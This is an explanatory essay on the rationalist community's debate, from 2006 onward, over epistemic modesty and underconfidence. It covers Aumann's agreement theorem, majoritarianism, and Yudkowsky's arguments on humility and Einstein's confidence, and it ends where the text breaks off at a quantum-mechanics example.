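# The rationalist case against modesty and underconfidence, 2006 to 2026

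## What the dispute is about

The rationalist case against modesty is a set of arguments about how far people should trust their own reasoning when others, especially experts, disagree with them. Writers on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, began to develop it in 2006. "Rationalist" refers to the community that grew up around those blogs, whose members study systematic errors in human judgment and try to correct their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the best known of these writers, came to think that people who learn to fear overconfidence often overcorrect, and stop backing sound conclusions or attempting hard projects. He attacks epistemic modesty, the view that people should form beliefs mainly from what others believe and give little or no extra weight to their own reasoning. Modesty also has defenders in the community, and Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic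 modesty* (2017) makes the fullest case for it.

In one of Lewis's examples, a student in an introductory economics class meets what looks like a knock-down argument against the minimum wage. If a worker's labour is worth less to a firm than the legal minimum, the firm will let the worker go rather than make up the difference out of charity. The worker loses a wage, the firm loses the labour, and nobody gains. Then the student finds a poll of 38 economic experts in the United States, who divide about evenly on whether a minimum wage costs low-skilled workers their jobs, but on balance lean in favour of having one. All 38 presumably know the introductory argument. Should the student become less sure, and by how much?

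The possible answers differ widely. Suppose the student began 90% sure that the minimum wage does more harm than good, and that the economists average 40%. If she ignores them, she stays at 90%. If she treats the whole profession as one judge, exactly as good as she is, she moves halfway, to 65%. If she counts herself as one voice among 39, she moves to about 41%. Lewis would have her move even closer to 40%, because the economists know so much more than she does.

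Nobody in the dispute recommends ignoring what other people think or do on every question. Lewis points out that someone who thinks bins are collected on Thursday has a reason to doubt it if they see every neighbour's bins on the street on Tuesday. Yudkowsky (2017) says in *Inadequate Equilibria* that he would defer to the market over his own opinion on the short-term price of a large company's shares. The dispute is about how many questions call for such deference, and whether an individual can tell which ones do.

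### The vocabulary

The student's 90% is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1 (here 0.9). Calibration is how closely stated credences match how often the claims turn out true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days when she gave rain a credence of 0.7. Most people are poorly calibrated. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, reports that when researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing an unknown number, the range contains it as little as half the time.

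Overconfidence is rating one's accuracy or ability higher than the evidence supports, as people do when they give ranges that are too narrow. Underconfidence is rating it lower, as when someone who has passed every practice exam expects to fail the real one. Both terms describe confidence relative to the evidence rather than temperament, so a loud person with excellent evidence may be underconfident.

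Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it. In Lewis's example, the peers Adam and Beatrice have heard all of each other's reasons about a tree, but Adam's credence that it is an oak is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4.

People take an inside view of a case when they judge it by its own details, and an outside view when they judge it by how similar cases, called the reference class, usually turn out. Lewis imagines a mother who plans to bet against Google's shares because she is sure that they will crash. Her reasons for expecting a crash are her inside view. If the reference class is day traders, their poor record gives an outside view. She might answer that she belongs in a different class, such as people who have spent twenty years selling online advertising, and then somebody has to judge which class fits.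 Daniel Kokotajlo raised a related complaint in 2021, which LessWrong's *Humility* page summarises. People had started to say "outside view" for analogies, trend lines, deference to the crowd and plain distrust of weird ideas, and they often spoke of *the* outside view, as though each case had one obvious reference class.

Object-level reasoning is about the question itself, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment. Meta-level reasoning is about how reliable the people judging the question are, such as whether economists or first-year students are more likely to get it right. David Christensen's *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026) gives an example of purely meta-level evidence, taken from the philosopher Adam Elga. A man in a sealed chamber does a calculation and feels confident of the result. He then learns that the chamber has too little oxygen for reliable thought, and that people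 short of oxygen still feel clear-headed. He ought to trust his answer less, even though he has learned nothing about the calculation itself. Defenders of modesty think that learning of expert disagreement should often lower a person's confidence in the same way.

### Three questions under one name

People who argue about modesty often treat three questions as one: what to believe when others disagree with you, how good you are at something, and whether to attempt something you might fail at.

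Yudkowsky quotes a passage in which all three questions appear within a few lines. It comes from the head of an effective altruism organisation. Effective altruists are donors and researchers who look for the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar. The passage recommends admitting some unpleasant facts in the abstract: one should expect to be below average at half of things, to be wrong about half the time on issues where experts disagree, and to perform badly at many things on a first attempt. The first concerns ability, the second belief and the third the likely result of trying. None of them is a reason not to try, though someone who took them to heart could easily be put off. Yudkowsky's own one-line summary of modesty also mixes the questions, answering the third entirely from the second: you cannot expect to do what people do not usually do, because you may be deluding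 yourself about being better than they are.

Christensen, who defends a form of modesty, connects the questions by arguing from a philosopher's ability to how firmly he should hold his beliefs. He imagines a philosopher with firm opinions on many controversial issues, who knows that equally well-trained colleagues reject each of those opinions. The colleagues do not belong to a single rival school, so one shared mistake would not explain their disagreement with him. In a 2020 survey of 100 philosophical questions, two philosophers picked at random were likely to disagree on roughly half. If this philosopher is right about most of his opinions, he is either extremely lucky or exceptionally talented, and he has no good grounds for confidence in either. Christensen concludes that he should hold his opinions less firmly. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to produce evidence of unusual ability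 or deny that the colleagues are peers on the questions at issue.

Such evidence is hard to interpret because "how good am I?" can be a question about a person's score or about their rank. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) tries to reconcile experiments in which people given difficult tasks overestimated how well they had done but also wrongly believed that they had done worse than others. On easy tasks both errors reversed. The same person can thus be overconfident about their score and underconfident about their rank on the same test, so a general charge that rationalists (or economists, or doctors) are overconfident means little unless the accuser specifies which.

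The third question is the easiest to separate from the others, since it depends on what could be gained and lost as well as on probabilities. Suppose a scientist accepts her field's judgment that her theory has a 5% chance of being right. Testing it would take her one year and, if it is right, would save the field a hundred years of work. On average, the test saves the field five years for the one she puts in. She can defer completely to her field about what is true, bet against her own theory at even odds, and still be right to run the test.

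Lewis recommends something very close to this. He separates a credence "by my lights", based on one's own weighing of the arguments, from a credence "all things considered", which also takes in what everybody else thinks. Several readers commenting on his essay preferred the plainer words "impression" and "belief". A person may work on an impression for years without believing it. Lewis's model is the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for unorthodox views on monetary policy because he sees himself as a "worker ant" nudging the profession towards the truth. Sumner also holds that a dictator who shared his opinions ought to carry out the consensus policy. Everett, writing in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, draws a similar distinction within rational belief itself. People who disagree with their peers should suspend judgment in so far as they want what is most probably true, but keep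 their original view in so far as they want beliefs that rest only on objective evidence and argument. Keeping the original view tends to serve the group's long-term interests, because somebody has to go on developing the minority position.

A person can also be confident in a view without being able to act on it, as Yudkowsky was in believing that Japan's central bank was creating too little money.

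It is less clear whether people can keep the two apart in practice, as Lewis admits. He suspects that few people can spend a career on an idea they expect to be a dead end, and he allows that researchers may have to be overconfident to do groundbreaking work. If so, teaching people to defer in their beliefs will also make some of them less willing to try things, even though deference doesn't logically require this. Much of Yudkowsky's complaint is about people he thinks this has happened to.

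### Humility and modesty

"Modesty" and "humility" are near-synonyms in ordinary English. Philosophers disagree about how to define either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility*, so Yudkowsky's distinction between them is his own. He first drew it in *The Proper Use of Humility* (Yudkowsky, 2006), which praises an engineer who is sure that a machine will not fail but builds in fail-safes anyway, and a student who double-checks the answers on a maths test. A second student reasons that no amount of checking can bring certainty, and so does not check at all. Yudkowsky notes that this student sounds humbler than the first but also wants to get home to play video games. A third student rejects advice to study harder, saying that he is not one of the smart kids. Yudkowsky calls this social modesty and thinks it has to do with a person's place in the group,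 whereas useful humility would make sense even for someone alone in a spacesuit, light years from any audience.

He writes that "to be humble is to take specific actions in anticipation of your own errors," and that someone who admits to being fallible but changes nothing is only boasting. Someone unsure whether a bridge will hold, for example, shows humility by adding cables. In the same essay, a creationist asks biologists to be more humble about evolution. LessWrong's *Underconfidence* page defines underconfidence as being more uncertain than one's evidence and prior beliefs justify. By that definition, the creationist is underconfident, but only about the theory he would like to be false.

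By 2017 the target had changed. The people in the 2006 essay mostly use doubt as an excuse, but the "modest epistemology" that Yudkowsky attacks in *Inadequate Equilibria* is a rule for forming beliefs, which conscientious people follow because they think it will make them more accurate. LessWrong's reference pages don't clearly distinguish the two. The *Humility* page describes modesty as letting a fear of looking arrogant govern what one thinks and does, a bad habit nobody would defend. The *Modest Epistemology* page neutrally defines modest epistemology as the claim that average opinions are more accurate than individual ones, so individuals should move towards the average even when they have strong arguments for their own view. That claim could be true, and showing that some people hide behind modest talk doesn't refute it.

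Lewis would easily pass the 2006 test. When he thinks he has had a new insight outside his own field, he assumes that he has probably misunderstood something or that the idea has already been published, and he searches the literature and consults specialists before going further. He also says that his complaint about rationalists has nothing to do with their failing to bow to people of higher status. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much one's own reasoning should count after all the checking is done.

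### The participants and their stake

Overcoming Bias started in 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. LessWrong followed in 2009 as a community site, with Yudkowsky's earlier essays as its core reading. Yudkowsky had no academic post and worked at a nonprofit he had helped to found in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep highly capable AI from causing a disaster. Hanson took the modest side. Both men accepted that perfectly rational people would converge on the same beliefs, as a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann implies under certain conditions. But Hanson thought that imperfect people also gain by moving towards one another, while Yudkowsky saw little reason to move towards someone who reasons badly. This difference carried over into their long exchange of blog posts on how suddenly AI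 might overtake humanity. Hal Finney, a software developer who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, went further than Hanson and took the majority's opinion as his default on most subjects. Lewis, a doctor by training, belonged to the effective altruism movement, which shared many members with LessWrong, and in 2017 he was researching biological catastrophes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, academic philosophers began to study disagreement rigorously as a group only this century.

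The question had practical consequences for MIRI. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 people put a great deal of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, the problem of designing AI systems and goals that remain safe as capabilities grow. He asks whether he should have concluded from academics' lack of interest that there was no useful work to do, since they would already have produced any results that were achievable. Someone who accepted that inference would have had to doubt both the danger and the ability of a few outsiders to see what a whole field had missed, and would probably have had to look for another job.

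Like the scientist with the 5% theory, a person could give the experts' doubts their full weight, end up with a small credence in catastrophe, and still think the problem worth a career because the stakes are so high. Lewis's rule allows this. It also allows some independent judgment in subjects with hardly any experts, as he thought was true of his own work on biological risks. Even there, he would have the pioneer imagine many equally reasonable people considering the same question and ask whether they would agree. But Yudkowsky thought disaster was the likely outcome if nobody solved alignment first, and a belief that strong, against the apparent view of most of the field, needed a separate defence.

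## The first argument over deferring to the majority, 2006 to 2007

When Overcoming Bias opened, Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing for some time about whether two people who respect each other can reasonably go on disagreeing. Their argument started from the theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

### Aumann's theorem

The theorem concerns two people's credences in some event, such as a coin landing heads. A prior is someone's credence before receiving any private information, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors are common knowledge between them, their posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have received quite different information and never reveal it to each other.

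Two people have the same prior if they would hold the same credences had they received the same information, so their current opinions can still differ. Aumann takes the assumption of a shared prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. The theorem also assumes that both people are Bayesians, who revise their credences exactly as probability theory requires, dropping the possibilities that new information rules out and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest.

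A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates this with an old puzzle in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if their own forehead is. Neither does. When the teacher asks again, both know, because each reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other child would have worked out the answer the first time. Both children could already see mud before the announcement, but they learned from it that the other also knew at least one of them was muddy.

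Aumann shows that his result fails if people merely know each other's credences. His example has four equally likely possibilities, which could be the faces of a four-sided die. Someone rolls the die out of sight, and Ann and Bob each give a credence that it landed on 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is a 4. The die lands on 1. Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. They disagree even though each can work out the other's credence. Ann knows that Bob would say 1/3 on a 1 or a 2, and Bob knows that Ann would say 1/2 whether the number was low or high.

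Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his credence, however. He thinks the die might have landed on 3, in which case Ann would think it could be a 4 and that he could be certain. Suppose he says "one third." If the roll were a 3, Ann would then rule out the 4 and drop to zero. She stays at one half, so Bob rules out the 3 and moves to one half as well. This ends the disagreement, even though Ann learned nothing new about the die from his remark.

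The proof is short. Call P the set of possibilities that remain open given only what is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Ann's private information divides P into cells, one for each thing she might have learned. If her credence q is common knowledge, she must have the same credence in every cell, or the chain of "I know that you know" would break somewhere. So in each cell, the probability that the event happens and the cell is the true one equals q times the probability of the cell. Adding up the cells gives

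p(event and P) = q × p(P),

which makes q the probability of the event given P. Bob's information divides P into different cells, but the same sum makes his credence the probability of the event given P too. Since they share a prior, there is only one such probability. Before Bob spoke in the die game, his credence was 1/3 in one of his cells and 1 in the other, so it couldn't have been common knowledge. Aumann calls the result mathematically trivial and says that he publishes it "with some diffidence".

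Another of his examples is closer to ordinary disagreement. Two people treat every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and has a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, while the other sees tails and has a credence of 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed once, both move to 1/2 when they compare credences. But someone who saw three heads in four tosses would also report 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, neither knows how much evidence the other's credence is based on, and each may be inclined to trust their own tosses more. Aumann's theorem implies that they will reach the same credence if they keep exchanging revised ones, though this may take several rounds.

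### Agreement without averaging

The theorem does not imply that people who disagree should average their estimates. Hal Finney gave a counterexample in December 2006, in a comment on Overcoming Bias. Two people have to estimate the probability that two coins have both landed heads. One sees only the first coin and the other sees only the second. Both coins are heads, so each person reports 1/2. Anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so each can infer that the other saw heads, and both raise their estimates to 1.

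These two people started with the same credence, and both were right to change it. Finney then changed the example so that they start out disagreeing. If everybody knows that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time, the person who has seen the first coin reports 0.5 and the one who has seen the second reports 0.6. The average is 0.55, but both should again move to 1. In the die game, Bob moved all the way to Ann's credence and Ann didn't move at all. The theorem requires ideal reasoners to end up with equal credences, but the value they reach depends on what each of them knows.

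In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson shows that two ideal reasoners with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Coming within 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred bits, and coming within 0.01 takes on the order of ten thousand, which is about a page of text. They don't have to share their evidence, because each revised estimate already carries information about it. Ideal reasoners would therefore not keep disagreeing merely because they would need a lifetime to tell each other everything relevant.

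### Cowen and Hanson on honest disagreement

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) applied these results to people. They thank Finney and Yudkowsky for comments. In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, they describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Two honest people who learn each other's opinions therefore can't blame a lasting disagreement on having different information.

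Cowen and Hanson grant that Aumann's proof needs strong assumptions, but they point to later work that reaches similar conclusions from weaker ones. For example, if two people are each nearly certain of the other's credence, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain, and so on, their credences must be close even without perfect common knowledge. Even people who make mistakes in their calculations can't easily explain a lasting disagreement by their different information. If they start from the same prior and keep disagreeing, at least one of them has made a mistake.

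That leaves differences in priors, and above all the assumption that one reasons better than other people do. Cowen and Hanson observe that people disapprove of this assumption when others make it. Someone who relies on it breaks a standard they hold others to, usually without noticing. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people deceive themselves about how well they reason, rather than lie to others.

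Aumann had been more cautious. He noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily", and thought this might count against the assumption of common priors. But he also saw that people who respect each other's intelligence might disagree because they suspect each other of systematic bias, such as a tendency to disregard unpleasant information. Such a disagreement can be honest, provided each person has a reason to think the other is the biased one. Cowen and Hanson doubt that people usually have such a reason.

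Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that two people can't reasonably keep different priors unless they disagree about where those priors came from. For example, two sisters might have the same information about a new business, but one is more hopeful only because of a gene she happened to inherit. The gene has nothing to do with whether the business will succeed, and if she had inherited the other version, she would have been just as comfortable with her sister's lower credence. Once she accepts this account of where her prior came from, she has no grounds for preferring it to her sister's. To keep her prior, she has to dispute the account and claim that her prior is connected to the truth in a way that her sister's isn't.

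Hanson's argument relies on the principle that people should be able to defend their priors from a standpoint that doesn't already assume them. Probability theory doesn't supply this principle, and someone could reject it. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, Aaronson gives a different reason for doubting that priors explain most disagreements. If people differed only in their starting assumptions, he writes, they would readily accept that each other's conclusions followed from those assumptions. In his experience, this hardly ever happens outside mathematics.

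### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *The Modesty Argument*, published in December 2006, describes the argument as a procedure for two people who still disagree after explaining their reasons to each other. Each treats the other's failure to be persuaded as further evidence and moves towards the other's credence, and they repeat this until they agree. Finney objected to this description with his example of two coins, and Yudkowsky responded by limiting it to humans who have common knowledge that they disagree. He admitted that he was defining a view he didn't hold, and invited its defenders to correct him.

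Hanson replied that he could criticise disagreement without having a procedure for resolving it. Someone who gives a claim a credence of 0.3 and its opposite a credence of 0.9 has clearly made a mistake, because the two should add up to 1. A critic might suggest scaling them down to 0.25 and 0.75 to show that better options exist, without insisting that those numbers are right. Hanson meant his suggestion of a middle belief in the same way.

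Yudkowsky's main argument is that the people in Aumann's theorem end up agreeing because each tries only to be right. Five accurate maps of a city will likewise agree with one another, but someone could also sit at home with the curtains drawn and invent five matching maps that are useless. Humans who set out to agree would be copying the "surface features of Bayesians" without the reasoning that makes Bayesians agree.

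This shows that the theorem itself doesn't support moving towards the other person, but Hanson's criticism still holds. If two maps of the same city conflict, at least one is wrong, and the owner of either has some reason to check. Yudkowsky's metaphor explains why redrawing both maps to match would be a poor way of checking, but it doesn't give either owner a reason to assume that the other map is wrong.

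Another argument for compromise doesn't depend on Aumann. Suppose evolution by natural selection is true, and you give it a credence of 0.99 while a creationist gives it 0.01. One common way to score credences is to square their distance from the truth. Your error is then 0.0001 and the creationist's is about 0.98, an average of 0.49. If you both move to 0.5, the average error falls to 0.25, and under this scoring rule averaging your credences can never make the pair less accurate overall. Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics. He says that someone who cared equally about both people's accuracy should even agree to the compromise, if drugs or hypnosis could make the new credences last. But he regards rationality as an individual's attempt to find out what is true, and the compromise raises your own error from 0.0001 to 0.25.

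He returned to the mathematics in a 2007 post, *The Error of Crowds*, described in LessWrong's *Article summaries*. The benefit of averaging depends on the scoring rule. If the score were the square root of each person's distance from the truth, the same compromise would raise the pair's average error from about 0.55 to 0.71. That would be a strange way to score credences because it rewards exaggerated certainty. But people scored this way would still want to hear each other's evidence, so the value of discussion must come from something other than averaging.

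A defender of modesty can answer that you don't know which of the two people you are. The creationist is just as sure that you are the fool, and the two positions look alike from the inside. If you might be either person, the compromise that helps the pair also helps you. Yudkowsky replies that people who are dreaming "do not know they dream; but when you wake you know you are awake." A dreamer may be convinced of being awake, but that gives someone who is awake no reason to doubt it, and doubting it would make them less accurate. Yudkowsky thinks he can likewise know that the creationist is wrong, even if the creationist can say the same about him. He gave a more formal version of this reply in 2017.

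He credits a related thought experiment with first turning him against modesty. On the day the first superintelligent AI exists, almost everyone who has ever believed themselves superintelligent will have been deluded, but the AI shouldn't conclude that it is probably deluded too. A reader pointed out that the AI could prove its abilities to other people, which a deluded patient couldn't do. The AI therefore has better evidence than the patient. The dreamer remark is less convincing when the only evidence is the feeling of being right, because the man in the chamber with too little oxygen feels clear-headed whether or not his calculation is correct.

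Yudkowsky also complained that people who professed modesty didn't practise it. He had twice seen a scientist accept that the field was probably right and the scientist's own theory probably wrong, then decide to carry on as before because science benefits when people pursue their own ideas. That can be a good decision, as it was for the scientist whose theory had a 5% chance of saving her field a century of work. But losing nearly all hope of success ought to change some people's plans, and Yudkowsky suspected these two of inventing a reason to keep theirs. He conceded that he was criticising the people and had not refuted the argument for modesty.

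### The majority as a default

In March 2007 Finney went beyond Aumann's theorem in a post called *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, arguing that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is more accurate and less biased than his own judgment. He thought people should compensate for their tendency toward overconfidence by giving substantial weight to the majority's view and departing from it only for very strong reasons. *Believing in the Majority* (2007), a blogger's same-day response, connects the argument to Friedrich Hayek's work on knowledge scattered through society and James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*. When many people each know a little and err in different directions, many of their errors cancel out.

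Most people reject majoritarianism, which is a problem for anyone who defers to the majority. Finney replied, in a passage Hanson quotes in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, that overconfidence might explain why most people reject the principle but not why he accepts it, since an overconfident person would be unlikely to choose to believe that the majority knows better. Hanson added that Finney was trying to avoid presuming that he knew more than others. Finney had to disagree with the majority about majoritarianism to hold the view at all, but he didn't have to disagree with them about the existence of God.

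Yudkowsky didn't accept this exception. He argued that if suspecting the majority of bias justifies rejecting its opinion here, it justifies doing so on other subjects too, and that the evidence for evolution is far stronger than the evidence that most people are wrong about majoritarianism. He is right that the exception needs the same kind of support as any other. But Finney had never ruled out exceptions, so the objection shows only that his position depends heavily on what counts as "very strong reasons".

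Readers raised more practical difficulties. One was whether the majority should be drawn from everyone alive, educated adults, or specialists in the subject. Another was that opinions may form two clusters, as they might on the age of the Earth in a town that is half evangelical, and the average is then a view that hardly anyone holds. One reader pointed out that most people would guess that Finney's eyes were brown, because brown is the most common colour. If his eyes were blue, anyone who had met him would be foolish to defer. A majoritarian can sensibly reply that most people would themselves defer to someone who had seen his eyes, but then people are deferring to whoever has the best evidence instead of to the majority, and somebody has to work out who that is.

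If everyone followed Finney's rule, the majority's opinion would also stop carrying information, because people would just be repeating one another. *Naming beliefs* (Finney 2008) took up a suggestion that would help. Rolf Nelson had noticed that people lacked a good word for what Lewis's readers would later call an impression, as opposed to a belief reached by deferring. Finney thought impressions were arguably more useful to hear about, even for majoritarians. When people report their impressions, the crowd has new information to average.

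### People who reason unequally well

Finney knew that the theorem seldom applies directly to real arguments. In *Modesty in a Disagreeable World*, he concludes that if A keeps disagreeing with B, A must be irrational or dishonest, or must think that B is. Two rational, honest people can therefore keep disagreeing if each doubts the other's rationality or honesty. Finney remarks that they then lack the mutual respect that "agreeing to disagree" usually implies. He also imagines an honest broker whom A and B both trust, and who trusts them. After talking to them, the broker can't keep disagreeing with either one, so if all three settle on an opinion, A and B will have come to agree through him without ever trusting each other.

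When the theorem doesn't apply, another person's opinion can still be evidence, and its weight depends on how reliable that person is. Suppose a woman has a well-founded credence of 0.9 in her answer to a yes-or-no question, then meets a man who gives the opposite answer. If he gets such questions right 80% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of her, her credence should fall to about 0.69. If he is right 95% of the time, it should fall to about 0.32, and if he is right only half the time, it should stay at 0.9. This calculation requires a fair estimate of his reliability and of her own, but not a common prior or common knowledge.

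A call between a customer named George and the phone company Verizon prompted Yudkowsky to write his essay. Verizon's staff had quoted George a data price of .002 cents per kilobyte, but the company charged him .002 dollars, a hundred times as much. George went through five levels of customer support, up to the floor manager, and nobody he spoke to could see the difference. The manager told him that everyone had given him the same explanation. Yudkowsky asks whether George should have begun to doubt his arithmetic. He plainly thinks not, though he admits that he is arguing from his own incredulity.

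Few people would disagree with him about George, but Hanson thought the story was misleading about such disputes, because people pass on stories about customers who turn out to be right, while Verizon is probably right in most billing disputes. Another reader replied that George could know more about himself than that he was a customer with a complaint. He might have test scores showing that he was unusually good at mathematics. The staff were all reading from the same system, so agreement among five of them was little more evidence than the word of one. They also had a motive not to see the mistake, since admitting it might have meant refunding many other customers.

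Hanson asked how people can tell that they are in a case like George's. He said that the feeling of being obviously right is very unreliable, and that people trust it far too quickly. Unless they have reason to think they make this mistake less than others do, they should dismiss other people's views less often than they feel inclined to. In their paper, Cowen and Hanson recommend looking for observable signs that people are deceiving themselves about how well they reason on a topic, and disagreeing only with those who show the signs more strongly than oneself. George could pass such a test. It is much harder to apply when both sides are intelligent and well informed because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, they may also disagree about which of them is more rational. Yudkowsky preferred to judge each case separately, knowing that he might favour himself, and thought that being modest in every case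 would be much worse. But he admitted that he couldn't fully explain where the argument for modesty goes wrong.

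## Essays on becoming stronger and attempting hard problems, 2006 to 2008

While Yudkowsky argued with Hanson and Finney about how far to trust other people's opinions, he also wrote about what people do after they admit that they make mistakes. In *The Proper Use of Humility*, he complains that the admission is easy to make. A lottery player points out that nobody can know the ticket will lose, and someone facing a problem says that it is probably too hard. Yudkowsky calls this kind of humility a "fully general excuse". Because nothing is ever certain, people can use the excuse against any conclusion, and in practice they use it against the ones they dislike.

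His remedy is to judge a humble thought by whether acting on it makes someone stronger or weaker. Physicists follow up small discrepancies in their models because they expect the models to work every time. Most disappear on inspection, but occasionally one overturns a whole theory. A physicist who modestly accepted that the model was right most of the time would have no reason to investigate them.

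A reader in a later LessWrong discussion argued that social modesty helps successful groups keep working together. People see themselves as more responsible for their successes than for their failures, so everyone in the group may want the credit, and modesty gets them to claim less of it. Yudkowsky could accept this, since his objection is to social modesty as a way of finding out what is true.

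### Confessing bias without reducing it

In *Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want to Become Stronger)*, from March 2007, Yudkowsky criticizes people who take pride in confessing their flaws. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, and he compares these confessions to the litany of sins that Orthodox Jews recite on Yom Kippur, striking themselves over the heart at each one. Even someone who has stolen nothing all year confesses to stealing, and the litany doesn't end with a promise to do better. When people recite that everyone is biased, overconfident and poorly calibrated, Yudkowsky wants them to say what they plan to do about it.

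He thinks the pride itself does harm, because people who are proud of confessing their flaws will resent anyone who offers a way to correct them. The offer sounds like a claim to be better than everyone else. He retells an old joke in which a rabbi and a cantor throw themselves down and cry out that they are nothing before God. When the janitor does the same, the rabbi nudges the cantor and whispers, "Look who thinks he's nothing."

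A post on Econlib (2008) argued similarly that people improve their understanding by studying specific errors rather than by telling themselves they are not as good as they think. One reader replied that overrating oneself is a specific and common error, so "be humble" is more usable advice than "overcome bias". The two views are compatible if people who try to be humble also measure their overconfidence. Someone who finds that their 90% ranges are too narrow can give wider ones and check later whether they widened them enough.

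The next day's sequel, *Tsuyoku vs. the Egalitarian Instinct*, is about the wish not to rise above others. Hunters in many foraging societies play down a spectacular kill to avoid envy. Yudkowsky argues that people who are ashamed of doing better than others will stop improving once they reach the average. He doesn't mind if they play down their achievements in public, as long as they keep aiming higher in private.

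This advice would be bad for someone who already overrates their standing, as Hanson thought most people do. But in the experiments that Moore and Healy reviewed, people tended to underrate their rank on difficult tasks, which were the kind Yudkowsky wanted his readers to take on.

### How much evidence it takes to single out a theory

In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test a prediction of Einstein's general theory of relativity. A journalist is supposed to have asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted the theory. Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. In his 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky discusses whether such confidence could ever be reasonable. One reader notes that no contemporary source records the remark, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't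 depend on it.

He measures evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis, or equivalently halves the number of wrong candidates. A test supplies one bit if the right hypothesis always passes it and each wrong one has a 50% chance of passing. If exactly one of 100 million equally likely hypotheses is right, twenty such tests leave about a hundred candidates.

| Evidence | Wrong candidates expected to survive | Credence in a given survivor |
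|---|---|---|
| None | 99,999,999 | 0.000001% |
| 20 bits | 95 | 1% |
| 27 bits | 0.75 | 57% |
| 34 bits | 0.006 | 99.4% |

Reaching a credence above 99% takes 34 bits of evidence, 27 of which are needed just to make the right hypothesis more likely than not. A dramatic experiment may supply only the last seven. Scientists who first hear of a theory when someone proposes to test it don't see the earlier 27 bits, so the theorist's confidence looks like arrogance to them.

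Yudkowsky argues that Einstein could not have got his equations right without already having enough evidence to pick them out. It would be a strange coincidence if he had only just enough. If the theory took 29.3 bits of evidence to single out and Einstein had 29.5, he should have thought it slightly more likely than not. With another ten bits he could have been 99.9% sure. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein probably had far more than he needed, because human brains use evidence inefficiently.

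The argument holds only if the theorist chose the idea because of evidence. A theorist who chooses an idea for its beauty has gained no bits of evidence unless beautiful theories are more often true. One reader cites William Thomson's 1867 proposal that atoms are vortices in the ether, which physicists then believed filled space. The proposal led to twenty years of mathematics and no physical results, yet as late as 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that it "ought to be true even if it is not".

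Einstein's theory had better support. Another reader lists four requirements that together leave only one possible set of equations, apart from an adjustable constant, including that the equations hold in every coordinate system and agree with Newton's theory in ordinary conditions. Newton's theory already summed up a huge number of observations, so agreeing with it was a demanding test. By 1919 Einstein also knew that his equations explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not.

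Hanson objected that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein may have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Yudkowsky replied that he had chosen Einstein because Einstein had already been right once, about special relativity. He added that luck can't explain theorists' successes in general, because they don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. Even if they propose ten wrong theories for every right one, he argued, the ones who guess right must have had a great deal of evidence.

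The arithmetic supports both men. If theorists choosing among 100 million hypotheses are right one time in eleven, their evidence and judgment supply about 23 of the 27 bits needed to single out the right one, which is most of them, as Yudkowsky says. But a theorist with only those 23 bits should have a credence of 9% in the new theory. To justify more confidence, the theorist needs something that the ten who are wrong don't have, such as Einstein's earlier success.

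A later reader complained that the argument also violates conservation of expected evidence, the rule that people shouldn't expect new information to move their credence in a particular direction, since they should have moved it already. If Einstein had weighed everything he knew and arrived at 55%, he would have no reason to go higher just because such a close balance is unusual. The bits argument can help an onlooker guess how much evidence Einstein had, but it is much less useful to a theorist deciding whether to trust a new idea.

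### The rules of science and private judgment

In May 2008 Yudkowsky chose a dispute in quantum mechanics as a case in which a careful individual should go beyond what science accepts. The theory's equations describe a particle as being in several states at once, but anyone who measures it finds only one. On the older account, the other states vanish at the moment of measurement, which physicists call collapse. On the many-worlds account, every outcome happens in its own branch of reality. The two accounts predict the same results for every experiment anyone has been able to carry out.

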